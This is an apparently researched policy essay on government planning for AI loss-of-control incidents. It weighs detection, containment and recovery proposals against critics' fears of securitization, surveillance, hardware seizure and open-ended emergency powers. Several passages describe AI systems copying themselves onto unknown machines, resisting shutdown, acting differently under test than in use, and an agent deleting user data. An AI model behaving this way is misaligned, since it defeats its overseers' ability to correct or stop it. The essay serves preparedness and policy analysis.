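# Securitization and emergency-power risks of planning for AI loss of control

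## What loss-of-control plans contain and what critics fear from them

Loss-of-control planning is a young branch of emergency planning. It prepares for a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A loss-of-control plan is a government document, law or procedure that sets out in advance who does what if officials suspect or confirm a loss of control. Most governments have similar plans for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks. For AI, much of the material so far is advice from researchers on what a plan should contain.

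Critics of this advice worry mainly about the governments that would follow it. They argue that a plan for an AI emergency could justify broad surveillance and emergency powers, hand AI policy to security agencies, use up official credibility on speculative threats, and set a precedent for seizing private computing hardware. Scholars of international relations call this process securitization, in which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience then accepts measures outside normal political rules. Emergency powers, a common measure of this kind, give an executive legal authority to act faster or further than ordinary law allows once someone has declared or determined an emergency.

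A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run those models. Planners care about compute because it is harder to move than a trained model. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a thief or a runaway program could copy to another continent. The copy would still need machines to run on, and planners could trace those through their owners, addresses and electricity bills.

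### What counts as a loss of control

People use "loss of control" for a very wide range of events. Near the mild end is a single misbehaving agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Early in 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread fast through Chinese technology companies and local governments, and China's national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand its user and delete emails or core production data. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a limited but real case of an AI departing from its user's intent. As long as the user can switch the agent off, it meets only half of the definition above. At the severe end is a system that no one can shut down, with copies on machines that nobody can identify.

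Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI-testing group Apollo Research, reviewed competing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic impact as a stand-in for both. From this plot they defined three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes too little harm to reach the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and means human extinction. They warn that none of the boundaries is exact.

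How often a plan is used depends on how it defines loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which limits the term to systems outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, also covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The OpenClaw deletions would count under the bill's wording. A plan based on the report's definition might never be activated, while one based on the bill's could be activated every week.

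### What governments would prepare

Four proposals contain most of the main ideas. The oldest, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), was written when the US National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risk. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institution RAND, identifies gaps in preparedness and makes recommendations. Zhang and colleagues fit their proposal to China's Emergency Response Law, which divides every emergency into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. They focus mostly on prevention and early warning, and compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Gruetzemacher focuses on responding once an emergency has begun and does not cover detection.

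Loss-of-control plans need a way to detect the problem. Wasil and colleagues relied mostly on people: regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers, a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and auditors stationed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A year later, Somani and colleagues were more concerned about the tests and monitoring used for detection. Developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently under test than in use. Their remedies include a shared definition of loss of control with agreed detection criteria, protection for whistleblowers, government tracking of compute, and possibly mandatory incident reporting. Zhang and colleagues add continuous monitoring for dangerous or suspicious user queries, and would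 have compute providers and authorities watch data centres for signs that a model is replicating itself.

The proposals give little detail on how a warning sign should lead to a decision. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. The plans lacked a trigger, meaning a statement of which facts must be found, and by whom, before anyone may use a power in the plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in production or several research findings that point the same way. The 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face had features of both levels, because it began inside an OpenAI test and ended in another company's systems.

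Gruetzemacher suggests that a containment measure becomes justified when the damage from an incident exceeds roughly the damage the measure itself would do. This rule of proportion is sensible, but it doesn't specify which damage counts. If officials count only harm that has already happened, they must wait for a catastrophe before using measures meant to prevent one, but if they count expected harm, the decision rests on a forecast about a system that nobody fully understands.

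Wasil and colleagues called for an AI emergency response unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. They also wanted regular drills and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies. Gruetzemacher would require each harsher step to be authorized by a higher level of government.

Containment means stopping the incident from spreading. In the loss-of-control scenario of Wasil and colleagues, the federal government has 48 hours to halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring AI and security experts together. The passage names no statute that would let it order the halt. Zhang and colleagues would have developers suspend access to the model and compute providers restrict the hardware it needs. Gruetzemacher's scheme is the most elaborate, and turns on what kind of incident it is:

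- In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast or too tightly for people to keep up. Gruetzemacher prescribes circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that officials install beforehand and can quickly reset, like the trading halts on stock exchanges.
- In an adversarial one, a system works against human efforts to stop it. The answer is escalation: deliberate steps that stay in force until someone verifies that the danger has gone.

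Both responses come in three classes of severity. The mildest stays within a single data centre, and the middle class restricts compute and networks more widely. The most severe allows enormous harm to ordinary life to prevent something worse, and Gruetzemacher reserves it for the gravest cases, with the highest political authorization. The weak point is that officials must be able to tell an accident from an adversary, which Gruetzemacher concedes without saying how they would do it. If they mistake an adversary for an accident, a quick-reset switch turns a hostile system back on, and if they mistake a software fault for an adversary, they bring on an open-ended emergency.

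More severe containment measures would themselves cut people off from services, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to arrange food supplies, medicine supply chains, backup power and continuity of government beforehand. These preparations help in any large disaster. They also serve a purpose specific to AI, because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect its harm to be manageable.

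The proposals cover recovery, the last stage, in the least detail. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that look for failures without assigning blame, followed by updated safety policies and regular exercises based on past incidents. Gruetzemacher adds that a recovery that restores the infrastructure but concentrates power would be inadequate.

### The four objections

The broadest complaint concerns surveillance and emergency powers. Early detection requires monitoring before any incident, so the monitoring is permanent and covers people who have done nothing wrong. A government looking for suspicious queries has a standing reason to look at what every user asks. Experts cannot agree on what a loss of control is, so the executive decides what justifies emergency powers, using evidence in a company's data centre that neither courts nor the public can inspect. If a contained system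 might have left dormant copies behind, as Gruetzemacher fears, no official can ever prove that the danger is over, and emergency measures that require such proof to end may last indefinitely. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says of a US shutdown bill that such a power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways".

Critics also fear that treating loss of control as a national security problem will put security agencies in charge of it, and that this could help cause the outcome the plan is meant to prevent. They expect these agencies to classify the evidence, shut out independent researchers and see every AI question as a contest with rival states. The agencies also have a use for the dangerous capabilities that the plan asks them to contain. Wasil and colleagues, who favour planning, wrote in 2024 that the United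 States would likely nationalize AI development after a near loss of control. In a companion scenario about stolen weights, they gave defence and intelligence agencies a possible role in securing the work. They also acknowledged that, after nationalization, a race with China could leave scientists too little time to learn how to build such systems safely.

People stop listening to a government that repeatedly warns of things that do not happen. Small AI mishaps are common, but the catastrophe these plans address has never occurred, so nearly every alert will be a false alarm. Planners make this worse when they treat plausibility as the threshold, because clever people can make almost any scenario plausible. Stix and colleagues, who want governments to prepare, warn that loose definitions invite "crying wolf" and feed the suspicion that the whole threat is speculative. After several false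 alarms, data-centre operators will hesitate when a real warning arrives. Officials will also have less public trust when they address the AI harms that people already suffer.

Critics fear that emergency controls on hardware would set a precedent for other seizures. Containment works through compute because compute is physical, and Gruetzemacher's lists for serious incidents include "compute infrastructure denial" and emergency compute controls. To use such measures, a government needs an inventory of who owns which chips, a procedure for taking control of them and a legal justification. Together these amount to a system of requisition, in which the state takes private property or compels its use, with or without compensation. A later government can use the same inventory and procedure for a different reason, such as supplying a military project, helping a favoured company or punishing a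 developer that has crossed it. Each use makes the next one easier to defend in court. Customers who run ordinary business unrelated to AI in the same data centres would also lose their service.

### Plans, requests for powers and laws

The strength of these objections depends on the document. Participants in the debate tend to conflate plans that allocate tasks under existing law, plans that propose new powers, and laws that grant them.

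China has an example of a plan that works within existing arrangements. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued emergency response guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and give procedures for each phase of an emergency. Because they are only guidance, they give officials no right to seize chips, and the hardware objection barely applies. The surveillance objection does apply, because the guidelines recommend automated, real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs, which can change what companies record about their users. How mild a plan of this type is also depends on the law behind it, since assigning tasks under a sweeping emergency statute is a serious step.

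The 2024 proposal by Wasil and colleagues calls for powers beyond those in existing law. A legislature would probably have to give inspectors the right to privileged access to company information, and the proposal itself grants no such access. It also puts no official credibility at risk, since Wasil and colleagues do not speak for any government. The objection about security agencies already applies, however, because the paper presents AI emergencies as national security threats from its subtitle onward, and that wording shapes which committees and departments take up the idea.

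The nearest American example of a law that grants powers is the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the secretary of Homeland Security issue shutdown orders, which are binding instructions to a developer or data centre to slow, suspend or stop an AI system. The objection about emergency powers applies directly to this bill, and critics can test it against the wording. The hardware objection is weaker than the bill's nickname suggests. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. Criticism of the bill's powers does not apply to the Chinese guidelines, which do not contain them. Nor can the bill be defended on the grounds that plans are merely paper, because it would grant legal powers.

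As of December 2026, the American bill has not passed. In late November it was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor was pressing for a vote before the Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, has 120 days from October to report, so its findings are due in early 2027. Its report is to cover AI risks, civil liberties and the consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) describes incident reporting as a central priority, with mandatory reporting under consideration. Leading AI companies have promised the White House that they will set up internal safety teams and hire outside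 auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026).

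## Describing the threat: risk management or security emergency

Anyone drafting a loss-of-control plan must describe the danger before assigning powers to deal with it. The drafter can present a runaway AI system as an enemy that threatens the country's survival, or as a hazard that operators manage year after year, as airlines and power stations do. Critics of securitization care about this choice because people will accept measures from a government fighting for national survival that they would refuse from a safety regulator.

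### How an issue becomes a security emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). On their account, a danger becomes a security issue only if someone persuades others that it is one. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the theory to American debates about AI.

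Securitization starts when a speaker with some authority, such as a president, a general or a well-known scientist, says that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, usually the state. The speaker adds that time is short and that the normal rules would get in the way. Scholars call this attempt a securitizing move. It succeeds when the audience that matters, perhaps a legislature or the general public, accepts the claim and tolerates measures that break those rules.

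As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of a threat was persuasive. The threat may still be real, since people can believe a false warning or ignore a true one. Showing that officials have securitized AI therefore doesn't show that AI is safe. Even proof that AI is dangerous wouldn't establish that emergency powers are a good response.

Liberia's response to Ebola in 2014 shows how a real threat can lead to both useful and harmful emergency measures. In August President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf declared a state of emergency, saying that the survival of the state required extraordinary measures. Two weeks later soldiers and police sealed off West Point, a poor, crowded district of the capital, with tens of thousands of people inside. Many residents tried to break out. Soldiers opened fire, a teenage boy died of his wounds, and the government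 lifted the quarantine after ten days.

In September the UN Security Council declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. That month the UN created its first emergency health mission, and the United States promised troops to build treatment centres in Liberia. Security language helped bring in money and soldiers after months of appeals from doctors, but some of the centres opened after the epidemic there had peaked.

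The Security Council asked governments to send help, while the Liberian government asked a poor district to stay locked in with the disease. Containing an AI would also require cooperation from the people closest to the danger, because the staff who run a data centre would have to carry out any order to isolate it.

### Riskification

The political scientist Olaf Corry thought scholars were stretching the idea of securitization to cover a different kind of politics. His paper *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) separates threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. For example, a burglar is a threat and a broken lock is a risk. For AI, the threat might be a model that is copying itself to other machines. The risks would include weak testing, stolen passwords and data centres with no practised way of cutting a model off.

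Riskification treats an issue as a possible harm and answers it with lasting precautions rather than emergency measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a scheme from Mark Rhinard and colleagues to distinguish the risk and emergency approaches from ordinary policymaking. Threat language justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival, while risk language justifies precautions and safety margins. In ordinary politics, officials weigh safety against cost, convenience and other goods.

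Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the risk approach "risk-based securitization", whereas Corry argues that it is not securitization. The disagreement matters for contingency planning because precautions can also expand. Unlike a threat, which can end, a risk lasts as long as the technology does, and so do the precautions against it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that constant talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent and lead people to police themselves. Corry later shared some of this worry. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) accept that making preparedness part of security policy may help governments prepare for distant dangers, but they fear it could also spread security measures further than anyone intended.

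Climate change is a partial counterexample to fears about the effects of alarming language. Politicians and campaigners have for years described it as a threat to survival. Some scholars expected this to excuse undemocratic emergency measures, but Oels (2012) reports that empirical analysis found no evidence of them. This offers only limited reassurance about AI, because a government that fears a particular AI system can at least try to shut down the data centre running it, while no government could end climate change with a similar action.

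### One clause written two ways

Suppose a plan has to cover a developer that finds copies of its model running on machines outside its control. A drafter who sees this as a security emergency might write:

> Rogue AI systems threaten the survival of the nation. When the Secretary determines that such a system is at large, the Secretary may take any measure needed to defeat it, including seizing data centres and inspecting user accounts. The Secretary may keep the evidence secret. These powers last until the Secretary certifies that the threat has ended.

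A drafter who sees it as a risk to manage might cover the same event this way:

> AI systems sometimes act outside their instructions. A developer that finds its model running on machines it does not control must tell the incident office within 24 hours and cut the model's access to its own networks. The office may order a data centre to suspend copies of the model for up to seven days, and only a court may extend the order. Developers must test their means of cutting access twice a year. The office must publish a report on each incident within 90 days.

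Both paragraphs let officials stop the copies. The first lets one person decide that an emergency exists, choose the response, hide the reasons and say when the emergency is over. The second bases the order on a fact that outsiders can check later, and limits how long the order lasts. It also puts much of the effort into preparation, requiring developers to practise cutting a model off before an incident.

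The opening sentences matter less than they seem to, because swapping them would not change the powers in each paragraph. A paragraph that opens with "AI systems sometimes act outside their instructions" could still grant an unlimited power to seize data centres, and a reader looking for alarming words would miss it. Tone still has some effect, since legislators who believe the nation's survival is at stake will probably ask fewer questions about the rest of the clause.

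The second version also has a gap, because it assumes that someone knows which data centres hold the copies. If nobody does, the office has no one to send its order to, and officials would want broader powers than the clause gives them. A drafter who prefers the language of risk must still write a provision for this case, with its own limits.

Writing a contingency plan is mostly ordinary risk management. A government can tell agencies whom to call, or require drills, without asking anyone to accept rule-breaking. Planners begin to securitize AI when they ask people to accept secret or open-ended powers on the grounds that survival is at stake. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw a similar line between reporting and control. They think developers could be required to report training and test results through normal politics, because drug makers and airlines already follow similar rules. But they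 think AI would probably have to be securitized before a government could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability.

Emergency laws passed in advance make it harder to see the line between risk management and a security emergency. Once a legislature has granted a power, an official who uses it breaks no rule, however drastic the measure. The persuasion that securitization theory describes has already taken place, perhaps years before the emergency. Critics who wait for an official to announce an emergency may be too late to object to the power itself.

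Official writing about AI already varies a good deal in tone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts from American government bodies, technical groups and news organisations. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67% of the codes concerned militarization and 3.34% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60% concerned militarization and 20.32% concerned regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, but acknowledge that the administration's politics may also explain some of the difference.

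These figures measure vocabulary, which is a poor guide to legal force. Biden's order used the language of risk management, but its reporting duty for developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for mobilising industry. The commission's report used far more warlike language but could only make recommendations.

### A danger to the nation or to humanity

A drafter who treats loss of control as a threat to survival must still say whose survival is at stake. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, argued that the answer affects whether rival states can cooperate. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, in which he asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone.

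His argument uses the idea of macrosecuritization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or humanity. There is no world government to act for humanity, so the great powers have to agree on the danger. They can do so if their leaders see it as a danger to humanity. Leaders who see it as a danger to their own nation fear rival powers more than the shared threat and look for an advantage over them.

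Sears examined three cases: attempts at international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. He proposed that three factors help determine which view prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the influence of the domestic groups that promote each view, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

Sears's cases support the claim that national framing and failed cooperation go together, but they don't show whether the framing causes the failure. Leaders who already distrust each other will tend to describe any powerful technology in national terms. Rivalry may therefore produce both the framing and the failure, in which case changing the framing would do little. Sears's first factor, the balance of power, is consistent with this explanation. A smaller problem is that his definition of failure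 includes states' failure to reduce the danger, so the claim that national framing leads to dangerous failures is partly true by definition.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the atomic bomb, builds on Sears but puts more weight on timing. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed at first about whether the bomb threatened everyone. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time many people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the weapon and found it hard to give up. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) are more sceptical. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, they argue that existing studies tend to neglect failed attempts at securitization and cannot easily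 explain why nobody has macrosecuritized nuclear weapons or climate change.

The biological weapons case can even support the opposite lesson. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that states dismantled their programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the treaty. The United States wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and this made everyone safer. National self-interest may have made cooperation easier.

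Appeals to humanity have problems too. Hobson and Corry, responding to Sears's earlier work on "existential security", ask who gets to define humanity and decide how to protect it. They fear that powerful states would present their own interests as everyone's and extend their security practices across the world. An AI plan could have this effect if a few countries claimed a right to inspect other countries' data centres on humanity's behalf while refusing inspection of their own.

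### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) became the main example in this debate. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, predicted that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years. He called it a matter of national security, wrote that the United States "must win", and expected the government to take charge of building it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the essay as threat-based national securitization, with the "free world" as the thing to protect and China as the main rival.

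Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, applied Sears's argument to the essay soon after it appeared. He objected that Aschenbrenner presented a policy choice as inevitable. He argued that once leaders accept that national survival depends on winning, they can no longer consider a pause or a joint international project. He also doubted that a country with a comfortable lead would slow down to make its systems safe. American scientists kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's bomb programme had failed, because the project itself had created new reasons to continue.

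Some readers of the critique accepted that Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives but pointed out that this doesn't show the alternatives would work. Others thought national security officials were the people most likely to persuade a Republican administration to take AI risk seriously. Aschenbrenner's defenders also noted that he wanted the lead partly for safety, since a country one or two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could stop for several months without losing its lead. Futerman replied that the poor record of national securitization is a reason to avoid it even if an appeal to humanity looks unlikely to succeed.

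This dispute is mostly about who should build advanced AI. A loss-of-control plan has a narrower purpose, and it can avoid part of the problem by describing a system that has escaped its operators without naming a foreign enemy, because the first steps of the response are the same whoever built the system. A plan that names China as the threat will be harder to share with Chinese officials when a system spreads between the two countries.

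### Predictions that help themselves come true

Others besides Aschenbrenner treated a security takeover as certain. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety advocate Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that the great powers threaten sabotage to deter each other from building destabilising AI. The policy writer Anton Leicht replied in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025) that predicting such a takeover helps bring it about.

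He describes a gradual process that begins when prominent people say that security agencies will soon run AI policy. Researchers and advocacy groups who want to keep their influence then rewrite their proposals in the language of security. Funding and staff follow, and the field eventually looks much as the forecasters predicted, though hardly anyone has asked whether the change was a good idea.

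Leicht notes that many of the forecasters stand to gain. Leading developers can use close ties with government to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors want the contracts. Safety advocates may hope that Republicans who dislike regulating commercial products will support regulating AI as a strategic weapon. The harms he lists fall on other people. Secrecy makes it easy to dismiss outside experts, who cannot see the evidence, and a military race may push developers to cut corners. He considers the change irreversible because agencies rarely give up budgets or secrets.

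At the time, Leicht could point to evidence that the takeover was not happening. The Pentagon's AI contracts were small, and President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. But by late 2026 the White House had placed its AI task force under the director of national intelligence. The change is consistent with Leicht's account, but officials may simply have been reacting to more capable systems and to incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. Leicht allowed that an external shock could bring security agencies in.

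His argument still gives planners a reason to check how they word forecasts. Wasil and colleagues may have sincerely expected nationalization after a near loss of control, but forecasting it can make nationalization look like the natural next step. Planners should present it as a decision that someone would have to make and defend.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, goes further and treats exaggeration as the main danger. Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international relations at Georgia Tech, compares AI with cyber policy, where talk of catastrophic attacks drew attention away from everyday espionage. He puts the chance of artificial general intelligence, a single system that exceeds people at every mental task, at about zero for 2027, 2030 and 2041. He expects more harm from overconfident officers and badly spent money. His point about incentives holds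 even if his forecast is wrong. But the Hugging Face breach did not require such a system, so doubts about general intelligence are a weak reason not to plan for smaller losses of control.

### Where security agencies are needed

Some parts of the AI problem are security problems however they are described. If foreign spies steal a model's weights, a consumer safety office can't do much about it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that security measures taken for national reasons can also protect other countries. An American rule that forces developers to guard their models' weights against China would also make the weights harder for criminals to steal. Safeguards that stop a model from helping with biological weapons would similarly protect other countries. They conclude that whether a security measure helps or harms the rest of the world depends on the specific threat and remedy.

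They nevertheless prefer risk management as the general approach, arguing that it is easier to sustain and leaves more room for international agreement. They also hope that AI will eventually become a subject of ordinary politics. Their study of 25 texts can't test their argument, because it examines how institutions write about AI and not which policies worked. The case for risk management is mainly practical, since governments already know how to run inspections and accident investigations, and courts know how to review them.

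A drafter can follow this advice without excluding security agencies. The plan can use the language of risk throughout, give those agencies specific tasks such as investigating stolen weights, and keep secret only the details that would help an attacker. The same document should set out the provision for a severe emergency in equally plain language, so that legislators can see how far it goes. Leaving it out would make the plan sound milder, but officials facing such an emergency would have to invent their powers under pressure.

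## Written plans compared with improvised emergency powers

A drafter who writes a clause for severe emergencies in advance assumes that officials will behave better with written powers than with powers they improvise during the emergency. This assumption could easily be wrong, because a power that already exists is easier to use. Legal scholars were debating this long before AI, mostly in connection with war and terrorism.

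### Four views of emergency power

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, argues in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) for a written emergency regime that becomes harder to extend the longer it lasts. He begins with the politics that follow a terrorist attack. Politicians pass repressive laws and promise safety, another attack comes anyway, and the next laws are harsher. He doesn't think a strict defence of every right would survive this cycle, because voters won't support a government that looks paralysed.

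He would therefore let the executive take extraordinary measures at once, for about a week, until the legislature can meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months. Another two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

Ackerman's timetable suits a danger that nobody can prove is over, because the emergency lapses when too few legislators vote to continue it. He objected to calling the fight against terrorism a war partly because no surrender or treaty would ever end it, and the dormant copies that Gruetzemacher fears would pose the same problem. The drawback is that after about six months, little more than a fifth of the legislature could end a containment order while the system was still spreading.

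In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that governments cannot keep written emergency powers from spreading into ordinary law. Officials and the public get used to the measures, courts keep citing the precedents, agencies built for the crisis stay open, and stronger measures seem necessary in the next crisis.

Gross would rather leave the law as it is. Under his proposal, an official who sees no lawful way to prevent a catastrophe may break the law, but must admit it publicly and let the public or its representatives decide whether to approve or punish. Abraham Lincoln did something close to this in 1861, when he told Congress that he had taken some measures "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them. Officials can't know the verdict beforehand, and Gross relies on that uncertainty to make them hesitate.

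Gross's model fits an AI emergency badly in one respect. A president who breaks the law in wartime can usually count on soldiers to follow orders, but an official who wants a data centre isolated needs the cooperation of a private company. The company's lawyers will ask what legal authority the official has. If the official has none, the company may refuse, because customers who lose service could sue it. Gross also wrote about violent crises such as wars and terrorist attacks, and set aside economic crises and natural disasters. A runaway AI system could resemble either kind of crisis.

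Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that emergency powers do the lasting damage that worries Ackerman and Gross. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments in an emergency must trade some liberty for security, and that courts and legislatures should mostly defer to the executive because it has the information and can act fast. They also doubt the "ratchet", the idea that each emergency leaves the state permanently stronger. They ask what would stop voters and politicians from restoring liberties once the danger has passed, and point out that Americans restored many after the Civil War and both world wars.

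*The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that statutes do little to restrain modern presidents, who answer mainly to public opinion and elections. If this is right, careful limits in a loss-of-control plan will achieve less than the drafter hopes. But political restraint requires voters to find out what happened, and in an AI emergency most of the evidence could be in a company's logs and classified files.

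Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, puts the most faith in preparation. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), she argues that leaders use the claim of emergency to persuade people to stop thinking, and that the remedy is to do the thinking beforehand. Her simplest example is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A bystander who has learned it can act within seconds because someone has already worked out the steps and taught them. She makes similar arguments about Swiss fallout shelters and constitutional rules for going to war. *The Ethics of Emergency* opens with a related passage from Machiavelli, who thought a republic that breaks its laws for good purposes teaches others to break them for bad ones, so it should have a lawful remedy ready for every emergency.

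In Scarry's examples, the people who must act or take shelter know the procedure. A first-aid manual would not help bystanders if only the health minister could read it. Her argument supports public plans that people have rehearsed, but gives little support to plans that a few officials wrote in private.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

Some of this disagreement is about facts, which researchers have tried to settle by comparing countries. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. That increase is relative to a low base rate, since most democracies don't decline in most years, so it doesn't mean that three in four emergencies end in democratic decline.

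About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency clauses. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt asked whether these clauses help governments do their job. They compared deaths from natural disasters, allowing for the severity of each disaster, and found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

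Neither result proves that emergency powers cause the harm. Governments declare emergencies during coups, insurgencies and wars, which damage democracy by themselves. A president who already intends to weaken the courts also has more reason to declare an emergency. Researchers can adjust for unrest, but they have no good measure of a leader's intentions.

Natural disasters avoid part of this problem because governments don't choose when earthquakes strike. But a country's constitution reflects its history, and countries with a history of weak institutions may be more likely both to favour a strong executive and to build houses that collapse in earthquakes.

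The studies also provide little evidence about the exact choice a drafter faces, because they compare countries with different constitutions, or years with and without a declared emergency. An American loss-of-control plan would rest on ordinary statutes, and nobody can observe the same AI emergency with and without a plan. Still, Bjørnskov and Voigt's findings weaken the assumption that a stronger executive saves more lives. A drafter who wants a broad power should be able to explain what officials could do with it that they couldn't do with a narrow one.

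### Ready-made plans that stayed secret

Since the Eisenhower administration, US officials have kept a set of worst-case plans called Presidential Emergency Action Documents. These are draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president could sign within minutes. They were originally meant to keep the government running after a Soviet nuclear attack. No administration has published one. Outsiders know about their contents from references in other government files, which suggest that early versions covered martial law, censorship, the detention of people considered dangerous and the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention before a judge.

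The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, obtained records from George W. Bush's presidential library showing that his officials revised the documents after the September 11, 2001 attacks. At least one document dealt with the president's wartime power over communications networks. Nobody outside the government can say whether the documents stay within the law. The government prepares them in advance, as Scarry recommends, but without the public deliberation that she thinks makes preparation valuable.

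Standard Operating Procedure 303 is closer to what an AI plan would contain, because it is a procedure for switching off privately owned infrastructure. It was developed in response to a badly improvised shutdown. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities in New York cut mobile phone service in several road tunnels, fearing that bombers might use phones as detonators. They did not warn the phone companies or the public, which caused confusion when people badly wanted to make calls.

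Federal officials and the phone industry agreed on the new procedure the following year. State or federal homeland security officials can ask for service to be cut in one place, such as a tunnel, or across a whole city. A national coordination centre asks them a series of questions to check that the request is genuine and necessary before passing it to the phone companies. The centre also handles restoring service.

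The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, requested the text in 2012. The Department of Homeland Security withheld most of it, and the group sued. A federal judge ruled for the group in 2013, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015. The appeals court accepted that publishing the procedure could endanger lives, for instance by helping a bomber block a shutdown, and held that the government didn't have to identify whose lives would be at risk. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

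Officials had a reasonable case for hiding the verification questions, since an impostor who knew them might be able to cut off a city's phones. But the redactions also kept the public from reading most of the rules for using the power. An AI plan could keep passwords, telephone numbers and technical steps for isolating a model in a secret annex, while its public text sets out who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long.

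### Powers a president could use today

If a loss of control happened tomorrow, the White House would start with existing law. Apart from the Defense Production Act, three federal statutes matter most.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives a president access to more than a hundred special powers in other statutes. To use them, the president declares an emergency, names the powers to be used and publishes the declaration. The Act doesn't define an emergency. Declarations expire after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents routinely do. Jimmy Carter's 1979 declaration over the Iran hostage crisis is still in force.

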